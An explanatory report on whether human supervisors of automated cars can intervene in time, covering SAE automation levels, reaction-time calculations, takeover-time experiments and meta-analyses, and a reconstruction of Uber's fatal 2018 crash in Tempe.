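# Human supervision of automated driving: whether a person can intervene in time, and whether analysing incidents prevents repeat crashes

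## Who supervises an automated car, and how many seconds they have

In automated driving, hardware and software do some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. Most of these systems have a human supervisor who should step in when the car makes a mistake. The supervisor may be the owner or a paid employee at the wheel, or a worker at a desk in another city. This arrangement assumes that the supervisor can notice and correct an error in the seconds before a crash, and that when nobody does, engineers can learn enough from the recorded data to prevent the same error from happening again.

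### The levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard for vehicle engineers, sets out the usual six-level scale for these systems. The human's job depends on the level.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | At most warns, or brakes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and watches the road |
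| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road at all times and corrects the system |
| 3 | Drives, under set conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives, under set conditions, and can bring itself to a safe stop | Rides, or is not there |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could, and can bring itself to a safe stop | Rides, or is not there |

The important boundary for supervision is between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the technology is driver assistance. *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarises this as "you drive, you monitor". From Level 3 upwards, the technology is an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task while it is on.

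An automation level describes the role that the design assigns to the human, even if the human doesn't perform it. In SAE International's own example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, but a negligent one. The manufacturer decides which level its system has. "Level 2" therefore describes what a car's driver should be doing and isn't evidence that drivers do it.

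### The supervisors

The driver of a Level 2 car has the most demanding of these jobs. SAE International uses the verb "supervise" for this job, which means monitoring the system, responding when it does something wrong, and dealing with whatever on the road it cannot handle. The driver must also take back the whole task immediately whenever the situation requires it, and the definition of Level 2 does not guarantee a warning first.

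Supervising an automated car is becoming more common. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes hands-free Level 2 systems spreading while the German carmakers that pioneered Level 3 are pulling back from it. BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the facelifted 7 Series, and Mercedes-Benz will probably do the same with the S-Class and EQS. The reasons include cost, weak demand and liability, which falls on the manufacturer while a Level 3 system drives but stays with the driver at Level 2.

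A Level 3 user may look away from the road. SAE International calls this person a "fallback-ready user" and requires only receptivity, meaning that the user can notice an alert without watching for it, as people notice a fire alarm. When the system nears its limits, it issues a takeover request and keeps driving for "at least several seconds" while the user resumes control. SAE does not specify how many. The user must also react to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, with or without a request, but need not notice that a side mirror has lost its glass.

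Safety drivers work in automated cars under test or in early service. *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of the terms in different countries' rules, distinguishes the safety driver, who normally sits in a driving position and can take over, from a "safety operator", who may monitor from another seat or remotely. The system under test may be meant to reach Level 4, where nobody needs to intervene. Until it does, the safety driver does roughly the same job as a Level 2 driver, but for whole shifts and with software that its developers expect to fail.

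Remote workers may assist an automated car or drive it. In remote assistance, the worker supplies information or advice while the car keeps driving itself. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object in its lane, and the remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, the worker steers, accelerates and brakes the car.

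Other bodies define remote assistance in about the same way. AVSC (2023), a best practice from an industry consortium, describes it as guidance without direct control of the vehicle. BSI (2023), the British standards body's vocabulary, excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions". The United Nations' drafters prefer the terms "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", and a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would clarify that both cover support for a system that still performs the entire driving task.

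Remote assistants are therefore not there to brake in an emergency, and the larger risk is that they give a wrong answer, not a late one. An assistant who mistakes a solid object for a bag sends the car into it. Training matters here, but common guidance on it is new. AVSC (2026) published baseline topics for training, qualifying and re-training remote assistants in August 2026. A remote driver, by contrast, has the same limited time to react as a person in the car, and the video link adds a delay. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 6 metres in a fifth of a second.

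### From noticing to braking

To prevent a crash, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, look at the road, understand the scene, decide what to do and move a hand or foot to the controls. Then the vehicle needs time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides the human part into nearly the same stages. It defines takeover time as the interval from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, to the moment the driver intervenes by braking, steering or pressing a button. Published averages range from under one second to almost twenty, depending heavily on the urgency of the situation.

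Some supervisors need fewer steps than others. A Level 2 driver who is already watching the road doesn't need to look up, while a Level 3 user holding a phone must put it down, find the hazard and get back to the pedals. Takeover time doesn't include what happens after the driver first touches the controls, so a driver can have a short takeover time and still brake too gently.

How much time the situation allows is simple physics. Suppose a stopped object lies a distance D ahead of a car travelling at speed v. In the t seconds before anyone brakes, the car covers a distance of vt. Braking at a constant deceleration a then takes a further v²/(2a). The car stops just short of the object if the two distances add up to D:

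vt + v²/(2a) = D

Dividing by v and rearranging gives the latest usable reaction time:

t = D/v − v/(2a)

The term D/v is the time to impact if nobody acts. If D is the distance at which the hazard first becomes visible, D/v is also the time budget. The term v/(2a) is the part of that budget that braking uses up.

Take a car at 65 mph (29 m/s) that can brake at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, with a stopped object 100 m ahead. The object is 3.45 seconds away. Braking uses up 2.07 seconds of that, which leaves about 1.4 seconds for all the human steps together, and any lag in the brakes comes out of the same 1.4 seconds. The same object at other speeds looks like this:

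| Speed | Time to impact (s) | Used up by braking (s) | Usable reaction time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 mph | 7.46 | 0.96 | 6.5 |
| 45 mph | 4.98 | 1.44 | 3.5 |
| 65 mph | 3.45 | 2.07 | 1.4 |
| 80 mph | 2.79 | 2.56 | 0.2 |

Higher speed leaves the person less time to react, because there is less time before impact and braking takes up a larger share of it. On a wetter road, where reduced grip limits braking to 5 m/s², the 1.4 seconds available at 65 mph fall to just over half a second.

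If the obstacle is moving, the time available depends on the difference in speed. The same car would take about 8 seconds to reach a truck 100 m ahead travelling at a steady 40 mph, which is why stationary objects on fast roads are much more dangerous than slow traffic.

The formula gives the last moment at which braking alone can avoid a collision. After that, steering into an empty lane may still work, and braking still reduces the impact speed. In the 65 mph example, a supervisor who brakes one second too late hits the object at about 45 mph.

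### Missed hazards and sudden errors

All of this assumes a missed hazard, meaning a danger on the road that is visible for some seconds and that the car fails to respond to. In a sudden error, the car itself creates the danger by swerving or by braking for no reason. The time available to intervene differs a great deal between the two, although people often discuss them as one problem of "paying attention".

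A sudden steering error can leave the supervisor less than a second to respond. A car about 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m of clearance on each side, so if it starts to drift sideways at 1 m/s, it leaves its lane in 0.9 seconds. To stop the drift before the line with a sideways correction of 3 m/s², the supervisor must start correcting within about 0.7 seconds. Looking ahead doesn't help, because there is nothing to see until the drift begins. Supervisors would save some time if their hands were already on the wheel, which hands-free systems don't require.

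When the car misses a hazard, a supervisor's attention helps a lot, though less than the formula alone suggests. A supervisor who sees a stopped truck far ahead cannot yet tell that the car has missed it. Suppose the car normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s². From 65 mph, it would start braking about 140 m before the truck, so the supervisor can learn that something is wrong only when the car passes that point without slowing. About 2.8 seconds of reaction time then remain. A supervisor who waits 1.4 seconds to see whether the car will brake is now 100 m from the truck and has used half of that time. Anyone who intervenes before the 140 m point will mostly be doing so when the car would have braked anyway, and few people keep that up for long.

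In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that failures that unfold within seconds and without warning need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process at all. She did not offer a human on standby as an alternative. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but sudden steering errors at motorway speed seem to fit her description closely.

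### Why watching is harder than driving

A supervisor who has enough seconds to intervene must also be watching, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes this unlikely. Designers see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The main one is monitoring a machine that nearly always works in case it fails, which is close to the task that people do worst.

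Part of the problem is that vigilance declines with time. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies going back to 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for no more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. The half-hour limit may not carry over exactly to a road, where more happens than on a laboratory display, but a supervisor is watching for errors by the car, and those are rare.

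Automation complacency is a separate problem that comes from experience with the system and can occur even in a short session. After a system has performed well for weeks, the person monitors it less closely. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board called a safety driver's prolonged distraction before a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, "a typical effect of automation complacency".

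If people become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable, they will detect rarer failures less well. Bainbridge expected this, writing that operators will not watch a display if a failure is very unlikely. She inferred this from vigilance research, without an experiment that varied the failure rate, so her paper supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

The size of the drop in vigilance matters because it offsets some of the benefit of a safer system. Suppose a supervisor misses one error in ten, and engineers then make errors ten times rarer. Complacency would cancel the whole gain only if the supervisor then missed every error. Improving the car is therefore still likely to reduce crashes, but multiplying the new error rate by the old miss rate would underestimate the risk.

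Bainbridge also pointed out that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and from more information, even a fully attentive person cannot check in real time that each one is correct. The person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

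Skill also fades without practice, yet a person usually has to take over when conditions are abnormal and the job needs more skill than usual. In the plants she described, operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, while a driver who looks up from a phone has a few seconds.

On balance, the argument about factories looks stronger for cars than for the plants that inspired it, at least where time is short. Many industrial processes give the operator minutes to work out what is happening, and a driver almost never has that long. But drivers of Level 2 cars still drive by hand on many trips, so their skills probably fade more slowly than those of a plant operator who only watches. A windscreen also shows more of the situation than a panel of dials.

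The common remedy is to monitor the driver with sensors that check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. SAE International describes such monitoring as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance from complacency, and considers it useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. Plant managers used to try something similar by making operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A driver can likewise look at the road without noticing what is happening on it.

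### After the supervisor fails

Some errors will get past any supervisor, so the second safeguard is to analyse incidents afterwards, using the recorded data to find out what went wrong, fix it and check that the fix worked. Parts of this are becoming a legal duty. In June 2026 a United Nations vehicle forum adopted rules that require automated driving systems to store safety-relevant data on board and manufacturers to monitor and report on real-world performance after deployment, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules do not bind every country yet. The forum adopted two parallel texts, and *Automated Driving Roles* lists one as binding on the countries that apply it and the other as having no direct legal effect until countries write it into national law.

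In full, the process has eight steps:

1. The car records what its sensors detected, what its software did and what the human did.
2. Staff select the events that deserve study, since no company can examine every hour of driving.
3. Investigators reconstruct the event moment by moment, including when the hazard became visible and when anyone reacted.
4. They look for the cause, which may lie in the software, in the supervisor's working conditions or in a decision that managers made long before.
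5. Engineers or managers change whatever caused the failure.
6. They re-test the changed system on the original event and on variations of it, and check that nothing else has got worse.
7. The company deploys the change to every affected car, in some cases through a formal recall.
8. Analysts watch for the same failure in later driving, because only its absence over many comparable situations shows that the fix worked.

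## Experiments that measure how fast people take over

Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on how many seconds people need to take over. Nearly all used driving simulators, because tests on public roads would put volunteers at risk of real collisions. A participant typically practises for a few minutes, switches on the automation and starts a secondary task, such as a game on a tablet. The simulated car then issues a takeover request, often a tone with a dashboard icon, a set number of seconds before it would hit an obstacle or reach another limit of the system.

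The simulator records every movement of the wheel and pedals, and cameras may follow the driver's eyes and hands. Researchers use these recordings to work out when the driver looked up, when they first steered or braked, and how rough the manoeuvre was. Fewer studies report crashes. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator studies and found that all of them reported takeover times but only eight also reported a crash rate.

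### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013), an early experiment from the Technical University of Munich and BMW, set the pattern for many later ones. The researchers put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator on a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h and told them that the automation was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a request. Each person drove for about 14 minutes, with a visually demanding task on a screen every minute or so. Then a car ahead swerved into the middle lane, revealing crashed vehicles, and the takeover request sounded at the same moment.

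Half of the participants had a time budget of 5 seconds and half had 7. Each person faced the situation only once, so nobody could learn from an earlier attempt. A comparison group drove the same road by hand and got no warning.

A startled driver may nudge the wheel without meaning to steer, so the researchers defined a takeover as the first steering movement of more than 2 degrees or the first press of the brake beyond 10% of its travel. Many later experiments copied these thresholds. The researchers excluded four people who had spotted the accident early, leaving 28 drivers in the automated groups.

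| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean time to first braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Mean time to first steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Mean peak acceleration after automation | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Mean peak acceleration, manual group | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given the shorter warning acted about a second sooner but still had less time left for the manoeuvre. At 120 km/h, a driver warned 5 seconds ahead must start braking hard (7 m/s²) within about 2.6 seconds to stop in time. The average driver in that group braked half a second before that limit. Three of the 15 made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although the middle lane was free.

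With either time budget, fewer than half of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. The researchers had kept the middle lane empty, so drivers who moved into it without looking came to no harm in the simulator. On a busy motorway, some of them would probably have hit another car.

The groups were small, and peak acceleration differed significantly between automated and manual driving but not between the 5-second and 7-second drivers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that drivers handle the car roughly after automation, even with 7 seconds to take over, than that 7 seconds is enough. Liang (2026) points out in a Delft doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, that 7 seconds still became a standard time budget in later experiments.

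### The results of 129 studies

Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in all. They analysed the data in three ways:

- The within-study analysis used experiments that had compared two conditions and kept everything else the same. It averaged the differences between them, in seconds. This is the best evidence about causes, but each comparison rests on 17 studies at most.
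- The between-study analysis correlated features of all the experiments, such as the urgency of the situation, with their average takeover times. It uses far more data, but the experiments also differed in other ways.
- A mixed-effects model combined both kinds of information. It predicted the logarithm of the takeover time from several features at once and included a separate term for each study, so that one unusually slow set of participants would not distort the comparison.

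The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the averages differed between experimental conditions, not how much individual drivers differed.

The within-study differences show what makes people faster or slower:

| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
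| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| Request instead of no request | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation, and sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. Holding a device slowed takeover in all three analyses, but the size of the effect is less certain. In the mixed-effects model, it raised the average from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, an increase of about 0.6 seconds, which is less than half the within-study figure. Much of the delay probably comes from putting the device down and moving an arm to the wheel. Urgency had a larger effect in the model. A driver who took 2.15 seconds in an urgent situation would take 3.43 seconds when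 there was little or no risk of a collision.

Age made no consistent difference to how fast people took over, even though some experiments compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people have slower reflexes, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that they compensate by driving more cautiously and getting less absorbed in the secondary task. That explanation fits the data, but older people may still be slower in emergencies, when everyone reacts as fast as they can.

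Estimates of how much an alert shortens takeover times differ widely. In a separate meta-analysis of 51 studies, takeover times were about 65% shorter with an alert than without one, and 15% shorter with a head-up display, which projects information onto the windscreen. Zhang and colleagues found a reduction of 0.58 seconds, about a fifth of an average takeover time. One possible reason for the gap is that without an alert, timing starts when the hazard appears, so the result depends on how easy the hazard is to see. The 51-study analysis also linked urgent requests to slower takeovers, which contradicts most of this literature, so its percentages deserve some caution.

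### Why drivers with more time take longer

Drivers who have more time use it to look around, check the mirrors and settle into a driving position. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly a driver can act from how quickly the driver sees a reason to act, a distinction taken from research on ordinary braking. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that median takeover times are 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it.

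Part of the effect comes from how takeover time is measured. If the car hits the obstacle after 3 seconds, nobody can record a takeover time of 4 seconds, and researchers usually leave drivers who never reacted out of the average. A short time budget therefore excludes the slowest responses, which lowers the average takeover time.

A 2024 experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which participants drove at 60 km/h, shows both the rise and its limit. The figures come from the review by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. The last column is the budget minus the mean takeover time.

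| Time budget (s) | Mean takeover time (s) | Time left after the first action (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.07 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 2.98 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 3.47 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 3.08 | 11.9 |

The 3-second budget produced the shortest takeover times, but it left the average driver less than a second to avoid the obstacle. A fast first action often means that the driver had no time to choose a good one. Drivers in a hurry tend to brake or steer harder and check less, as they did in Munich. An alert that shows where the hazard is could be worthwhile because it may help the driver choose the right manoeuvre, even though Zhang and colleagues found that it doesn't shorten the average takeover time.

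### How long a warning should be

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to determine a sufficient time budget. The budgets recommended in the experiments they tabulated ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. They proposed splitting the budget into the takeover time and a buffer for the manoeuvre that follows. In the experiments with usable figures, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds, for a total of about 8.7 seconds.

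I would not treat 8.7 seconds as a threshold for safety.

In eight of the eleven experiments in the table, the recommended time budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Finding that 7 seconds works better than 4 shows that 4 is too short, but it does not show whether 10 would be better still.

Warnings can also come too early. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the time budget grows past the takeover time and then slowly get worse, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may take an early request for a false alarm. This account is qualitative, and they have not yet fitted it to data. They would prefer a car that predicts how long its driver will need and adjusts the warning to match. That would help a driver who is holding a phone, if the prediction is right for slow drivers as well as typical ones.

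Long warnings also require the car to detect problems far ahead, 333 metres away for a 10-second warning at 120 km/h. This is feasible for the end of a motorway or a mapped construction zone. Liang's thesis excludes sudden hazards, such as an obstacle entering the lane, on the grounds that they need an automated fallback. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about fast failures in 1983.

### Failures without a warning

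A car can request a takeover only when it has recognised that it needs help. At Level 2, the more dangerous case is often a hazard the car misses, which researchers call a silent failure and have studied much less. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times that Zhang and colleagues collected came from conditions without a request.

The most informative study on this is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), with 106 drivers in three experiments using real cars on a test track near Gothenburg. In the two experiments that bear most directly on silent failures, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object they were looking at. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

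Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the same 76 drivers second by second. Each had supervised a Volvo for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h behind another car, while a safety driver in the back seat simulated reliable automation. They then met an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. It came into view over a crest about 11 seconds ahead, but the lead car then hid it until swerving out of the way about 3 seconds before the obstacle. The participants' car neither braked nor gave a warning.

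Most drivers seem to have noticed something early. In the larger experiment, the median driver showed a visible reaction, such as a change of expression or posture, about 7.5 seconds before the obstacle, but didn't steer until about 1.5 seconds before it. The lead car blocked the view for much of that interval, so hesitation explains only part of the delay. Still, about half the drivers who crashed never steered, a third never put a hand on the wheel, and none braked.

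Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to how many crashed. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel, 9 crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to (26%). These groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Pipkorn and colleagues think that holding the wheel might help when the car suddenly steers the wrong way.

The crash rate was almost the same for the inflatable car (8 of 30) as for the garbage bag (13 of 46), so it seems unlikely that drivers hit the bag simply because they thought it was not worth avoiding.

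Drivers who trusted the car were more likely to crash. Of the 46 who said they had trusted it to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 with low trust did. The median low-trust driver also began steering 0.8 seconds earlier, which is about 16 metres at 70 km/h. Nearly all of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them about its limitations and most had received classroom training. The drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers, but it is hard to see why hitting an obstacle would make people report more trust.

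These drivers were watching the hazard and waiting for the car to respond to it. A system that checks only for open eyes and hands on the wheel would have classed many of them as attentive. The test had artificial features, including an empty track, a soft obstacle and a researcher in the back seat, that could have made drivers more or less careful, so the 28% crash rate is not an estimate for public roads. It does show that attention and instruction together are not enough to keep a substantial minority of people from crashing.

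Simulator studies show similar results. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later with hands-off automation than when driving by hand, and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed.

One possible remedy is to show drivers what the car has detected. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested displays projected onto the road view with 48 drivers, who each faced six silent failures. One display drew boxes around the objects that the car had detected, and another drew its planned path. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the path most increased their trust. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. However, a driver must notice that a pedestrian has no box, which is probably harder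 than noticing an alarm. More trust could also be harmful, given what happened in Gothenburg.

### Why real takeovers are probably slower

Participants in these experiments usually know that they will have to take over. In *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), each person made three 15-minute drives with six takeovers in each, or one every two and a half minutes. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes a similar series of trials, in which a voice asked drivers to take control while some of them did a memory task. Even in experiments on silent failures, participants often have reason to expect a failure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) told 24 drivers that the automation might cause collisions, then had it steer towards a motorcyclist in every automated trial. The warning did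 little harm there because the study was testing a way to measure drivers' sense of control, but it would be a serious problem for an estimate of reaction times.

People respond about a second faster the second time they are asked to take over, and in 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis, the same participants went through several conditions. Even the half-hour drives in Gothenburg are short compared with the weeks of trouble-free driving that build up complacency.

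Simulator studies may also overstate takeover times, because participants are in no physical danger and may feel less need to hurry. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers in automated cars under test in California, which took only 1.14 seconds on average. But those were test drivers whose job was to watch for errors, while many simulator participants were playing games, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of simulators themselves. For an ordinary owner who isn't expecting trouble, the published averages are more likely to be too short than too long.

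### The slowest drivers

Even an accurate average would not show how many people run out of time. Takeover times are skewed to the right: nobody can react in much less than half a second, but some people take very long. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has this shape. If the mean is m and the standard deviation is s, the share of drivers who need longer than T seconds is

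1 − Φ((ln T − μ)/σ), where σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which statistical tables list.

This example uses a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, close to the average in the meta-analysis. In experiments with means of about 2.5 seconds, the standard deviation among drivers is often between 1.0 and 1.35 seconds, so 1.35 is a reasonable choice for the laboratory. The spread is probably wider on the road, where drivers may be tired, drunk or asleep. To show the effect of a wider spread, the last column doubles the standard deviation, a figure that is assumed, not measured.

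| Time since the request | Not yet acting, s = 1.35 | Not yet acting, s = 2.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 32% | 29% |
| 5 s | 6% | 12% |
| 7 s | 1.2% | 6% |
| 10 s | 0.1% | 2.3% |

Both columns have the same mean. After 3 seconds the columns look almost identical, but after 10 seconds the second has nearly twenty times as many people who have not yet acted. A fleet that issues 100,000 takeover requests would have about 130 late responses in the first case and about 2,300 in the second.

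Small experiments are likely to miss the slowest people. With the narrower spread, a group of 20 participants has almost a four in five chance of including nobody who needs more than 7 seconds. Published averages also usually leave out anyone who never responds. Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from cases beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget.

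Eriksson and Stanton recommended using full distributions of takeover times instead of averages, and *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) repeats that recommendation. Eriksson and Stanton recorded takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Many of the slower drivers were probably just taking their time, but a takeover time alone cannot show which of them would have been just as slow in an emergency.

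## Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an automated car had killed a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software, and a safety driver was behind the wheel. Uber intended the system to reach Level 4 eventually, but at the time it still relied on the driver to correct its mistakes.

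The crash left an unusually complete record. The NTSB had the software's log, video of the road and the safety driver, and her phone records, so it could reconstruct what she and the car did to within a fraction of a second.

### The last ten seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | 35 | The car starts to speed up because the speed limit has risen |
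| 6 | 44 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | New classification: unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | New classification: vehicle, standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Still a vehicle, now with a predicted path along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
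| 2.6 | 45 | New classification: bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Still a bicycle, now with a predicted path along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | New classification: unknown object, standing still, partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | New classification: bicycle, in the car's path. The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 1 | 43 | The safety driver looks up |
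| 0.2 | 40 | Suppression ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The safety driver starts to steer left |

The car lost a little speed before the alert because it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, not because it was responding to Herzberg. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's earlier positions and on a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to follow that lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Each time it changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions. As a result, until 1.2 seconds before the impact, every path it predicted for Herzberg had her either standing still or travelling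 along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road.

Herzberg covered roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds. A straight line through her past positions would probably have shown, well before the emergency, that she was heading into the car's lane, however the software classified her. Because the software had lost that history, its plan at 1.5 seconds was to pass to the right of a stationary object, even though she was walking from left to right.

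A correct classification would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although it might have predicted a crossing from her speed if it had classified her as a pedestrian for long enough. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-block. Uber had trained the drivers for this on a test track with motorised dummies.

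### One second of suppressed braking

The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back the braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression.

The safety driver received no alert when this one-second suppression began. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes one, but the NTSB's final report explicitly says there was none.

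After that second, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It never braked hard just to reduce the severity of an impact.

Uber wanted to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. This was a reasonable worry with immature software, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may cause a crash behind it. Another vehicle had hit the test car from behind in 25 of the 37 earlier incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, though the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking. The NTSB accepted that a pause could make technical sense, but considered it a risk on public roads unless other safeguards made up for it.

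The Volvo came with an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing commands if both systems issued one. That left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency.

### Whether a person could have stopped the car

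Whether a driver could have intervened in time depends on when a human could first have seen Herzberg. In the forward-facing video, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact. If a human could not have seen her any earlier, even an attentive driver would have had less than a second to start braking.

Investigators concluded that people could see much further than the camera. Four days after the crash, at the same time of night, a police officer drove the car at 5 mph towards a colleague in dark clothing who was holding a bicycle, and could see the colleague from 637 feet away. The low speed and knowing what to look for made the colleague easier to spot. But the street lighting was good, and nothing blocked the view from the moment the radar first detected Herzberg.

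The NTSB estimated how long the safety driver had to respond, using two starting points. The first was when the radar detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then at the end of a curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane, so the NTSB also counted from when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact and about 243 feet from the crash site. It found that to avoid the crash, the driver had to brake fully within 3.5 seconds of the detection, or within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight. It therefore concluded that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

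These deadlines look slightly too strict. The NTSB calculated that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph at 0.92 g, the braking that police measured on that road. It appears to have subtracted all 2.1 seconds from the time to impact: 5.6 − 2.1 is 3.5, and 3.9 − 2.1 is 1.8, which rounding could turn into 1.9. But the time to impact assumes constant speed, and a car braking to a stop travels only half as far in those 2.1 seconds as one that keeps its speed, so braking uses up only about 1.1 seconds of the time to impact.

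With the reaction-time formula from the first section, t = D/v − v/(2a), the result for the straight is as follows:

- D = 243 feet = 74.1 m
- v = 44 mph = 19.7 m/s
- a = 0.92 g = 9.0 m/s²
- t = 3.77 − 1.09 ≈ 2.7 seconds

From the radar detection, at 350 feet, the same formula gives about 4.3 seconds.

The extra 0.8 seconds on the straight would give many more people time to take over. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, people took over in about 2.15 seconds on average when the situation was urgent and their hands were free. If individual times vary as they do in the laboratory, nearly half of people would miss a deadline of 1.9 seconds, but only about a quarter would miss one of 2.7 seconds. Those laboratory drivers had often been busy with something else, so a safety driver who was watching the road with a foot over the brake should do better. But most of them had heard a takeover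 request, and in Tempe the request came too late.

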